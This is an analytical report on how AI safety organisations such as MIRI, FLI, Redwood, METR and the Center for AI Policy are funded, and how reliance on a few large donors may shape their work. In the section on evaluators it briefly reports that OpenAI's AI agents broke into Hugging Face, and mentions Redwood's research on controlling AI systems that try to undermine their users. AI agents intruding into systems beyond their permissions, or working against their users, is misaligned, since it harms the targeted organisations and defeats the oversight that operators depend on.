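MIRI had received $514,853 by Christmas Eve, with more than $1 million of the match still unclaimed. It received another $1.29 million in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on December 31, the last day gifts counted towards the match. MIRI thought donors had rallied to secure the full match. This may be right, but December 31 is also the last day American donors can make a gift that is deductible in that tax year. A match that expired in mid-March would be a better test of MIRI's explanation.

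Exchange theory also implies that leaders who attract people with a cause can't change it without losing them. MIRI went from trying to speed up AGI to worrying about it, and then from research to campaigning to stop it, yet it has survived. One explanation is that its supporters cared about reaching a good future with very powerful AI, and accepted new methods as long as that aim stayed the same. The 2025 drive gives this some support, since 155 returning donors supplied 62 per cent of the money. But MIRI has had thousands of donors since 2000, and nobody outside it can tell how many didn't give because they disliked the new strategy. Its reserves also delayed the test of donors' support, because MIRI could publish the book and hire the new staff before asking them for money.

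### A gift that began as a publicity stunt

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, including Max Tegmark, a physicist who is now its president, and Jaan Tallinn, who has given it money and sits on its board. Early in 2015 Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI. Its *Finances* page describes his money as seed funding for the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety, so FLI was funding other people's work almost from the start.

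The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show no single receipt of $10 million. FLI took in between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2018, or $10.4 million in total. Either Musk paid the $10 million in instalments and supplied almost all of FLI's income for four years, or some of it reached researchers by another route. By 2020 FLI's income was under $500,000, and its officers worked without pay.

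Buterin's gift arrived the next year, apparently without much advance planning. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of all the coins to promote it. Their value on paper then passed $1 billion. He expected the bubble to burst, so he hurried to exchange some of the coins for Ethereum's currency and donated the proceeds to several causes. FLI calls him its largest donor by far, and the filings clearly show when his money came.

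| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |

The contributions that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received in 2021 were worth $670.5 million at the time, but it never had that much to spend. FLI lost $123.6 million on the assets it sold that year, and its accounts in the German parliament's lobbying register show a further investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022. Subtracting both losses leaves about $396 million as an estimate of what the gift was finally worth. The estimate is uncertain because the contributions may include small sums from other people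 and FLI may have transferred some assets without selling them. The estimated amount is more than 800 times what FLI spent in 2020.

FLI calls the gift "unconditional" and says that part of it serves as an endowment, a fund kept to pay for its work over many years. It also says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

### Where the money went

Most of the money left FLI's accounts in 2022, when it made $372.7 million in grants. Much of this went to organisations FLI had helped create. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile compiled from grant filings, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, and describes both as related to FLI. FLI must have made the larger grant in 2022, although Kindora dates both to 2025, because the Lightcone Foundation reported revenue of $163.3 million for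 2022, according to Siviq, another site that reproduces filings. The $25.0 million grant probably dates from the same year, since it exceeds FLI's grants in 2023 and 2024 combined.

Together the two grants would be half of the $372.7 million. Kindora's list doesn't account for most of the rest. The Lightcone Foundation spent $10 million in its first year and had $147.7 million left at the end, so FLI's grant to it was closer to a transfer of savings than to spending.

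These arrangements may explain how FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025 after starting the year with $5.1 million of its own. FLI says it did little fundraising that year and covered the gap from funds that function as an endowment. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 don't show a fund of that size, so a related organisation probably held the money.

FLI's founders once needed Musk's money to start a grant programme, and FLI now funds groups it doesn't run. Kindora lists $1.5 million for an international association for safe and ethical AI, $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI and global risk, and $120,000 for The Future Society's advocacy on the European Union's AI Act. FLI has also supported Encode, which campaigns for AI laws in the United States. In 2025 grants made up $26.7 million of FLI's $46.2 million in spending, so other groups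 have reason to guess what its founders want.

At the same time, the Future of Life Institute has spent much more on persuading the public. It spent about $1.0 million on marketing and communication in 2023 and $1.9 million in 2024, then $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, though the last category may be broader. It now promotes a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and a campaign called "Protect What's Human".

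Buterin doesn't like this direction. CryptoPotato reports him as saying that his donation to FLI doesn't mean he agrees with its current politics. He fears that large political campaigns over AI safety could produce authoritarian results or a worldwide backlash. FLI showed him a roadmap in 2021 and has since explained to him why it departed from it, but the roadmap wasn't a condition of his donation. He has put $40 million of his own money into approaches he prefers.

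FLI's leaders again moved first, and they went against the wishes of Buterin, who had given them nearly all their money. This is an unusually clear case of a donor failing to steer a group. But Buterin had already handed over the money, so the case isn't evidence that large donors have little influence in general.

### One large gift or many appeals

The formula for the cost of refusing a donor, q × (G − R), shows how much FLI benefited from receiving Buterin's gift all at once. If Buterin had given $40 million a year for ten years, renewing the grant each January, FLI could have replaced about $5 million of that a year, judging by its other income in 2023. If a political campaign had then raised the chance of losing the grant by 20 percentage points, its expected cost would have been 0.2 × ($40 million − $5 million), or $7 million a year, which is more than FLI spent on media and outreach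 in 2025. Because he gave everything at once, G was zero by the time he objected, and FLI lost only his goodwill and whatever he might have given later.

FLI says this independence helps its work, and there is a good case for that. It refuses money from large technology companies, governments and anyone trying to build AGI, which would be harder if it had salaries to pay and no reserves. Donors can also be wrong, and if Buterin is mistaken about political campaigns, it is better that he couldn't stop this one.

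Asking for money repeatedly takes up a group's time and makes it harder to plan, as MIRI found. Before the two late gifts, it expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In its 2025 appeal, it couldn't say whether it would hire one or two people for its communications team or many more. Its income also follows the price of cryptocurrency, and MIRI thought that a fall in late 2025 might have reduced gifts. Having 350 donors doesn't protect it much from such a fall if the richest ones own the same asset.

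MIRI's 2025 fundraising drive gave it a reason to answer donors' questions that it hadn't had in the six years when it wasn't asking for money. During the drive, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety donors, pressed MIRI for a list of its projects and what each had cost. The reader suggested that MIRI could at least give the hours worked on any research too dangerous to describe. A staff member replied in December 2025 that MIRI had begun keeping research private by default years earlier, for fear of speeding up superintelligence, but that this wasn't why it had published no full list of outputs and budgets.

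FLI's leaders face less pressure from donors. The president and the executive director, both founders, received $466,421 and $391,144 in 2022, after years in which the officers were unpaid. These may be reasonable salaries for running an organisation of FLI's new size, and the board has a policy on conflicts of interest. The Lightcone Foundation has disclosed that its board president and treasurer are from the same family, which is legal and not unusual in a family foundation. But if a group depended on annual gifts, donors who were uneasy about the salaries or the family relationship could ask for changes before they gave again. At FLI the main check is a board of five that includes some of the founders.

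Outsiders can still embarrass a group that doesn't need their money. Forum users learned that FLI had considered a grant to a foundation connected with *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish newspaper that critics called far-right. Tegmark then posted an official statement explaining why FLI had rejected the proposal, and answered questions about his brother, who had written for the paper. The critics had no grant to withhold, so in Hirschman's terms they had voice without exit, but they got an explanation. Criticism like this depends on someone noticing a scandal, so it is unlikely to expose a programme that is merely wasteful.

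Repeated fundraising is a weaker check on an organisation when one donor can make up for what others don't give. MIRI told its supporters that their response would be especially important for its plans, and they gave a little over half of what it wanted, even with the match. That could reflect lukewarm support for the new strategy, or it could be a good result for a group that hadn't asked in six years. Moskovitz then gave more than five times as much as all of them combined, so their response no longer affected what MIRI could afford. Together with the $10 million MIRI had expected to hold, the new money gives it about $26 million, or a little over three years of spending at its 2026 budget. His influence may grow as that runs down, because MIRI will then need another large gift from him or a similar donor.

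A donor can avoid both extremes by promising a fixed sum and setting the dates when the group may spend it. At the end of 2024, MIRI held $6.1 million under such a restriction. The restriction expired in 2025, freeing money equal to about four-fifths of MIRI's spending that year. Donors must have given most of the $6.1 million before 2023, because MIRI's total revenue in 2023 and 2024 was much less than that. MIRI was a research institute when they gave most of the money, but in 2025, when the money became available, it spent twice as much on outreach as on research. The restriction stopped MIRI's leaders from spending the money early but did not let the donors take it back.

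## Coefficient Giving: many organisations with one main funder

Dustin Moskovitz, whose $10 million gift was bigger than MIRI's fundraising target, gives far more to AI safety through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. MIRI could change its strategy without asking donors because it had savings. A group without savings has to think about its next grant, which in AI safety often comes from Coefficient Giving.

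### Who holds the money and who picks the grants

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started a private foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that they decided not to hire their own foundation staff. Instead, they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on a research project that became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. According to Observer, a news site, Good Ventures holds and pays out the couple's money, while Coefficient Giving researches and recommends grants. Good Ventures had about $10 billion in November 2025.

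Good Ventures sometimes chooses not to fund opportunities that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, and the staff offer these to other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025 (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), so roughly four-fifths still came from one couple.

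A member of staff investigates each possible grant. The organisation takes some applications, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving money, notes that staff usually find grantees through their own research. In principle they fund a group if a dollar there would do at least as much good as a dollar anywhere else in the budget. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation's president, Emily Oehlsen, described how staff now decide faster. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. In one case staff approved $10 million just 12 days after their first conversation about the project, an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Fast decisions help a group that is about to run out of money, but this process leaves a group's prospects to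 the judgement of two people.

Recently the staff have encouraged existing grantees to ask for more when they renew. They recommended a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. That is more than double what Epoch had received in the previous four years. A three-year grant gives a director some freedom at first. But Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and when the grant ends it will need either another of that size or several new funders.

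Coefficient Giving also helps to create groups. Walker thought most citizen groups had formed at their patrons' bidding, but Nownes and Neeley found that independent founders had started most of them. AI safety may be moving towards Walker's description. Oehlsen wrote that her staff consider it part of their job to help create organisations that they think should exist but don't. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is an open call for people to found ambitious AI safety projects. In 2026 the staff also approved their largest AI safety grant so far, up to $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. We can't tell from the grant's size whose idea Resolution was.

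In his letter, Alexander Berger, the chief executive, warns that this approach can lead to the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. A founder who answers a call for particular projects doesn't need to change aims to please the funder, because the funder helped choose them at the start. This influence would be very hard to detect by looking for changes in a group's aims.

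### How big a share, and of what?

Little money went to AI safety until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites one estimate that the field spent about $9 million in 2017. Another estimate put spending by effective altruists at about $40 million in 2019. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a dollar does the most good.) Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and Oehlsen expected the year's total to pass $1 billion.

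That last figure is a projection. The others are commitments, which are firmer but aren't payments. Epoch's $68 million, for example, covers three years. The projections have also changed quickly. In March 2026 Berger wrote that the organisation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main funders and how much each gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

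| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $30 million | About $50 million |

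On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70 per cent of the money in 2025. Its share would fall to about 56 per cent in 2026, even though its giving would more than double, because other funders expect to increase theirs faster. The bulletin's figure of $400 million is higher than Coefficient Giving's own $351 million, probably because the two counts include different grants, but using the lower figure hardly changes the share.

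*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, gives a much lower share of 30 to 40 per cent, based on about $336 million in grants since 2017. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million for 2024 and 2025 alone, so the essay's total must be out of date or cover only part of the work. The higher share is more credible for recent years.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the movement, maps the groups that warn about AI. She found that Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used her research to argue that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

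Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 gives a total of nearly $3 billion. The total rose by almost $2 billion in a year, which is close to the $1.8 billion that the funders in the table expected to give in all of 2026. Nearly a quarter of the year remained, so her total probably includes a lot of money that funders had promised or forecast but hadn't paid. She may also have added donors and groups to the map. The total doesn't measure spending on political campaigns, since much of what these funders support is technical research and training.

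### The price of an awkward opinion

Take a group with a budget of $5 million that gets 80 per cent of it from one funder. Its director is thinking of calling for a law the funder considers unwise. Suppose this would add 10 percentage points to the risk that the funder doesn't renew the grant, and nobody else would replace the money. The expected cost is

0.10 × $4,000,000 = $400,000

Now suppose that ten funders each give the group $500,000. If one of them objects to the law, the expected cost is 0.10 × $500,000, or $50,000, which the director would probably accept. If all ten object, the expected cost is $500,000. This is more than with the single funder, because the group's whole budget is at risk rather than 80 per cent of it. So having many funders makes a director freer to speak only if the funders disagree with one another.

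As with donors who give by post, having ten funders protects the group from losing at least 80 per cent of its budget only if they decide separately. If all ten object but decide independently, the added chance of such a loss is below one in two million. It may be one in ten, the same as with a single funder, if they all follow the same adviser.

Coefficient Giving advises over 20 individual donors on AI safety, so some of the funders a group lists may not be independent of Coefficient Giving. Its staff say they fit their suggestions to each donor's interests, so the donors' choices should differ somewhat.

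They also acknowledge the problem of concentration, writing in 2025 that Good Ventures and their own organisation had blind spots that other funders could correct, and that they had been slow to expand technical research. Many of their top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. If such a group refuses to let Good Ventures pay more than half of its budget, every dollar it raises elsewhere allows it to accept one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal matching grants to encourage giving by others.

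One grantee, writing anonymously on a forum, described the opposite experience. It said it was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy around the start of 2023 when the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $200,000. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the smaller of the group's proposed budgets, minus the $200,000. Under that rule, raising money elsewhere doesn't increase what the group can spend, and the other funder's grant in effect goes to Open Philanthropy.

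This is testimony about a single case. The person who first made the case public had the order of events wrong, and later withdrew the suggestion that Open Philanthropy had broken a promise. An employee replied that they couldn't identify the grant, but agreed that a funder that has agreed to a grant shouldn't then cut it by the full amount of someone else's gift. A researcher whose grant had shrunk in this way thought it perfectly reasonable, because he had no use for the extra money.

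### Losing a second funder

In 2022 AI safety groups briefly had another very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Bankman-Fried's exchange and collapsed with it that November. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this removed about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. Groups didn't get promised grants they had counted on, and FTX's bankruptcy also led to demands that they return money the fund had already paid (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). A group that had spent the first half of a $1 million grant could lose the second half and also have to repay the $500,000 it had spent.

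The effects on particular groups are harder to trace than the total. One researcher has written that Open Philanthropy paid part of his salary after an FTX grant fell through. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. This funding evidently kept some people at work who would otherwise have had to stop.

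The collapse also weakened groups that had never applied to FTX. Suppose that, in the $5 million example, the Future Fund would have replaced $1 million if the main funder had left. The expected cost of calling for the law would then have been 0.10 × ($4 million − $1 million), or $300,000. The collapse raised it to $400,000, although neither the group nor its funder had done anything.

### When Good Ventures withdrew

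In 2024 Good Ventures stopped supporting several kinds of work. This was a different sort of shock, because the donor still had the money and chose to spend it elsewhere. Those affected included groups linked to the rationalist community and, by several accounts, people who study whether AI systems could be sentient and groups that work with American conservatives.

Critics on discussion forums claimed that this went further than leaving a few areas. They wrote that a group associated with certain ideas or people could no longer get money even for unrelated, high-quality work. One critic called this a blacklist and attributed it to Moskovitz's worries about his reputation and his ties to the Democratic Party. Another, who was more willing to accept political caution, thought that people around Open Philanthropy felt pressure to conform. At least one of the critics ran a group that had lost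 funding. The critics knew the field well, but they were partly inferring a secret policy from refusals, and a funder can refuse a group for many reasons.

Coefficient Giving has publicly confirmed part of this. It wrote in 2025 that some conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. It argued that a policy group's donors affect whom the group can persuade, so a right-of-centre group does better with recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a European group with European donors. This argument is sensible and could be true even if Moskovitz also wanted to avoid the association, but it doesn't explain why Good Ventures would stop funding research on AI sentience.

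Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and is separate from FLI's Lightcone Foundation, was left with a large shortfall. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried to fill some of the funding gaps, giving over $19 million in its next round instead of the planned $5 million to $15 million. A person who helped choose those grants estimated that the excluded groups had recently been able to reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. These groups therefore faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did.

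Groups that changed their work to keep a grant are harder to find. One critic had the impression that Open Philanthropy had pushed FAR AI, a research group, away from research the group considered important and towards training newcomers. This would be steering if true, but the critic was describing somebody else's experience. Most of the groups in these accounts seem to be cases of selection, in which a group keeps its views and loses money.

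Not all the exclusions were permanent, at least for Moskovitz's own money. Critics had named MIRI as a group that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund, and Moskovitz later made his large gift to it. He is also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking fund that Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, announced in 2026.

Some groups have closed or shrunk for more ordinary reasons. The founder of Coordinal Research, which was building software for safety researchers, published an account of its failure in May 2026. Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million, and AI companies had released similar tools. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes him as saying that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." With ten funders, he would have had more chances to explain his tools, though they might still have failed.

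### Two ways to pay for an evaluator

Redwood Research and METR both study the dangers of advanced AI systems, but they have made opposite choices about money. Redwood works on ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to undermine its users. METR tests powerful models, including some that companies haven't yet released. OpenAI brought in both groups after its AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026.

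Redwood has long relied on large grants from Coefficient Giving. For one of them, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million over 18 months for general support. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood's revenue then fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Charities often record a grant as revenue in one year and spend it over several, so a sharp fall in revenue doesn't necessarily mean a financial crisis. Redwood kept operating and spent $2.9 million in 2024, but its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, so it couldn't have gone on like this indefinitely. The tax filing doesn't explain the gap in donations and isn't good evidence that the funder had lost interest.

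Coefficient Giving has clearly been interested in Redwood since then. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant. Oehlsen wrote that her staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years. The figures roughly agree if the $36 million covers one year, but they may refer to different grants. On Oehlsen's figure, Redwood can expect about $35 million a year, 12 times what it spent in 2024. Once it has hired enough people to spend that, each extra percentage point of risk of losing the grant will cost it an expected $350,000 or so a year, unless other funders would replace the money.

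METR has tried to avoid depending on any single donor. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million to the organisation METR grew out of. METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts and other foundations from outside the usual network. People who know the field have written that METR also avoided taking Open Philanthropy's money for a time to limit conflicts of interest.

METR's caution may have made other groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy. A forum critic pointed out that METR and another research group with similar concerns had taken a large part of the money that didn't come from Open Philanthropy. Because such money was scarce, other groups then had fewer alternatives if Open Philanthropy turned them down.

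METR also depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, which no foundation can provide. It can test such a model only if the company allows it to, and no law obliges the company to do so. Resource dependence works the same way for access as for grants. If OpenAI refuses, METR can't get OpenAI's unreleased model from anyone else. Redwood is less exposed to this risk to the extent that it can study public models.

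### Do the ties to Anthropic matter?

Relying on Coefficient Giving would compromise these two evaluators only if it had a stake in how they judged AI companies. Critics argue that it does, because its founders and main donors have close ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025.

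In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz had moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle early in 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The stake was worth about $500 million that November. Any gains from the shares can now benefit the couple's causes but not the couple themselves. Causes well beyond AI also stand to benefit from such investments. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that some of Coefficient Giving's own investment gains will go to fighting malaria. Someone at Coefficient Giving with no interest in personal wealth could therefore still want AI companies to do well for the sake of these causes.

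Critics accuse these donors of funding work that AI companies can accept, such as research on safer models, and avoiding groups that want the companies to stop. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason. Forum critics make the milder claim that, in their experience, a grantee could mix criticism of Anthropic with praise, but took some risk by saying that the company did harm or should stop.

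Defenders reply that the donors' concern about AI is sincere and started long before the profits. Tuna says they invested before it was obvious that AI companies would make money, and they gave $1 million to FLI about a decade ago. The donors also fund severe critics, as Moskovitz did with MIRI. Tallinn, who led the same funding round at Anthropic, is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. *Transformer*, which reported Elmore's accusation, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and told its readers so.

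These examples are good evidence against the simple version of the charge, that donors punish anyone who criticises Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* likewise found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced a grant, though also no mechanism to prevent that. But the examples don't rule out selection, which can happen without insincerity or threats. Suppose two groups start with $1 million a year each. One tests models for companies that have promised to be careful, and its budget grows by 50 per cent a year. The other campaigns for a halt, and its budget grows by 10 per cent a year. After five years the first has $7.6 million and the second has $1.6 million, even though both groups said what they believed throughout and the halt campaign's donors raised its grant every year.

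One forum writer has proposed testing for selection by checking whether groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than the field as a whole, as they should if selection is at work. The test is useful, but a donor who owns no AI shares might make the same choices because they think a halt is politically impossible or that the people campaigning for it aren't very good at it. Comparing donors who hold similar beliefs about AI but differ in whether they own AI shares would be more informative, as would checking whether a donor's grants change after they sell their shares. For Coefficient Giving, a list of the groups it refused would also help.

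### Wealth from AI company shares

The question will matter more if AI companies' employees become major donors. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Using the company's valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, *Transformer* put the combined pledge at about $37.8 billion, nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated fortune. The founders haven't named recipients. If a tenth of the pledged money went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $378 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to it in 2025.

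Stan reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast covers every cause, from universities to malaria, and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially to do so on June 1, 2026. Both companies were still planning to list when Stan's article appeared on September 4, so donors mostly couldn't yet spend the money Berger was forecasting.

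Some of the wealth is reaching charities without the companies going public. In February Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares to investors, and OpenAI holds similar sales every year or two. One OpenAI shareholder wrote that an article on gaps in AI safety funding had persuaded him to sell $200,000 more in shares than he had planned and give the money away. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin's figure of $250 million is an estimate of how much of that will go to AI safety.

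This kind of funding can fall when an advocacy group succeeds. Suppose the $5 million group's main funder gives away a fixed fraction of its AI shares each year, and a strict new safety law cuts their price by 20 per cent. The group's $4 million grant falls by $800,000, even if the funder supports the law and admires the group. This needn't stop the group from campaigning. If its campaign raises the law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, the group's expected loss from campaigning is only $40,000. But if the whole field gets the law passed, every group with a funder like this loses a fifth of its grant from that funder.

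New donors could still make the field freer, especially if some own no AI shares or dislike one another's favourite groups, but much depends on who advises them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety over the next several years, and says very few people are available to find and check projects for them. If most of these donors rely on Coefficient Giving's staff, the same two people may decide whether a group gets money from any of its ten funders.

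## The Center for AI Policy: an advocacy group that ran out of grants

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for strict laws on advanced AI. It started in June 2023, reached its full staff of ten in January 2025 and ran out of money a few months later. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was one of eight funders that refused to help CAIP in its last year.

Surveys of existing groups miss cases like this (survivorship bias), and most groups that fail leave few records, but CAIP left many. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published a plea for donations that became the first of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). The posts argue that AI safety donors pay for too much research and too little lobbying. Green-Lowe was defending his own group and had just lost his job, so his view of the donors' motives should be checked against what they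 wrote to him. A former employee later published an account that was more critical of CAIP.

### Two years in Washington

Four volunteers who had never worked in politics founded CAIP. Much of this team left soon after CAIP hired its first professionals in the winter of 2023. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder with good connections in AI safety, left in the spring of 2024. According to Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined to work on legislation, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and wanted to do research and writing instead. Green-Lowe ended up running the group, editing its bill and, until October 2024, writing all its grant applications.

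CAIP published the bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. It would require developers of the most advanced AI models to pay for a private audit before release. A small new government office would check the audits and could block a model if it wasn't satisfied, so the former employee describes the bill as a licensing system. Large data centres would have to meet security standards, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. People who together lost at least $1 billion in an AI disaster could sue. The government would get emergency powers to stop an AI system that was causing a catastrophe. A revised version in April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on officials, to make it easier for Republicans to support.

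The bill would not have paused AI development. Green-Lowe wrote that congressional staff would discuss audits, but when CAIP mentioned a pause, they stared blankly and the meeting soon ended. So CAIP had already softened its demands to suit Congress, and there is no known evidence that it did so to please its donors.

CAIP reported 406 meetings with congressional staff in just under two years, or about 50 a quarter. Green-Lowe says CAIP met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. If so, Congress, which has 535 members, had only about 50 such people on average. This is possible, since many offices had nobody who followed AI closely, but the low number suggests that "most" is an overstatement.

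Green-Lowe said three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, none of which passed. Outsiders can't check this because he wouldn't name the offices, which would break Washington's rules of discretion. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen other bills. It was the only group listed as endorsing one of them, which would have spent $5 million to help DNA suppliers check who their customers are.

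The former employee said nobody really knows whether all this had any impact. Green-Lowe says CAIP cost roughly $2 million, or a little under $5,000 a meeting. CAIP held the meetings to build relationships that would matter after a future AI disaster, when Congress would want a bill quickly. Donors in 2025 had to decide whether to keep funding CAIP for a benefit that might arrive in ten years or never.

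### A funder that doesn't need a consensus

CAIP's most reliable institutional backer was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supported it more than once. The fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's home page, it organised about $152 million in gifts between 2019 and 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation". The funders first agree on a set of "recommenders", originally six, who read the applications. Each recommender then states a marginal value function for every applicant, which estimates how much good each extra dollar would do given what the applicant already has (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). An algorithm takes the recommenders in turn and gives out money according to their functions. The recommenders discuss the results, change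 their numbers and run the algorithm again. The funder can still make grants that didn't come out of this process.

Suppose two recommenders each have $400,000 to give away in grants of $200,000. The first recommender values a lobbying group's first grant at 9 and its second at 4. The second recommender values every grant to the group at 1. Both value every grant to a research institute at 6. The first recommender therefore funds the lobbying group and then the institute, while the second funds the institute twice, so the lobbying group gets $200,000. If a committee averaged the two opinions instead, it would value the group's first grant at (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, which is less than 6, and the group would get nothing.

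The fund intends this result. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that every recommender is excited about. That suits a group like CAIP, which some people in the field liked and others doubted. The fund has since diluted the effect a little. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which presumably allocates part of the money according to the recommenders' average view.

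The Survival and Flourishing Fund couldn't keep CAIP going by itself. It expected to distribute $34.92 million from Tallinn in its 2025 round (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). There were 89 recipients (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025), so the average was about $392,000, or less than three months of CAIP's costs. The fund had also announced that it would limit its funding of groups with 501(c)(4) status, which CAIP had chosen so that it could lobby freely.

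Some of the 2025 money came as matching pledges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says applicants who accepted a match got a boost in their evaluations. But a match helps popular groups most. If a group has a $300,000 pledge that matches gifts dollar for dollar and can raise only $100,000 from others, it collects $100,000 of the pledge.

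### One month of cash

In 2024 several donors wrote CAIP cheques of $100,000 or more after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took him about 80 hours to find a new employee and about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary, so he hired as fast as he could. In 2025 funding fell by more than half.

By May 2025 CAIP had $150,000 in the bank and was spending $133,000 a month, nearly all of it on staff. Green-Lowe was waiting for answers from FLI, a few other sources and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which would probably not pay until September or October. At that rate, operating from June through September would have cost $532,000, so even a grant from the fund could have come too late. Green-Lowe saw no sensible way to shrink the organisation, because two lobbyists already had to cover every office in Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

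He asked the public for money instead. CAIP's newsletter had just over 2,000 followers, who would have had to give nearly $800 each to cover the $1.6 million annual budget. Later that year, roughly 350 people gave MIRI $1.8 million, enough to fund CAIP for a year. But MIRI had built its readership over more than two decades. CAIP's staff had spent two years talking to congressional aides, and one reader of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that hardly any of the staff had ever posted there.

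Another reader wrote that he wasn't donating because he couldn't judge a lobbying group from outside, and the professional funders had seen the same case and turned it down. This reason probably occurred to many people. If small donors reason like this, then when a foundation refuses a group, the group also loses some of the gifts that would have replaced the grant.

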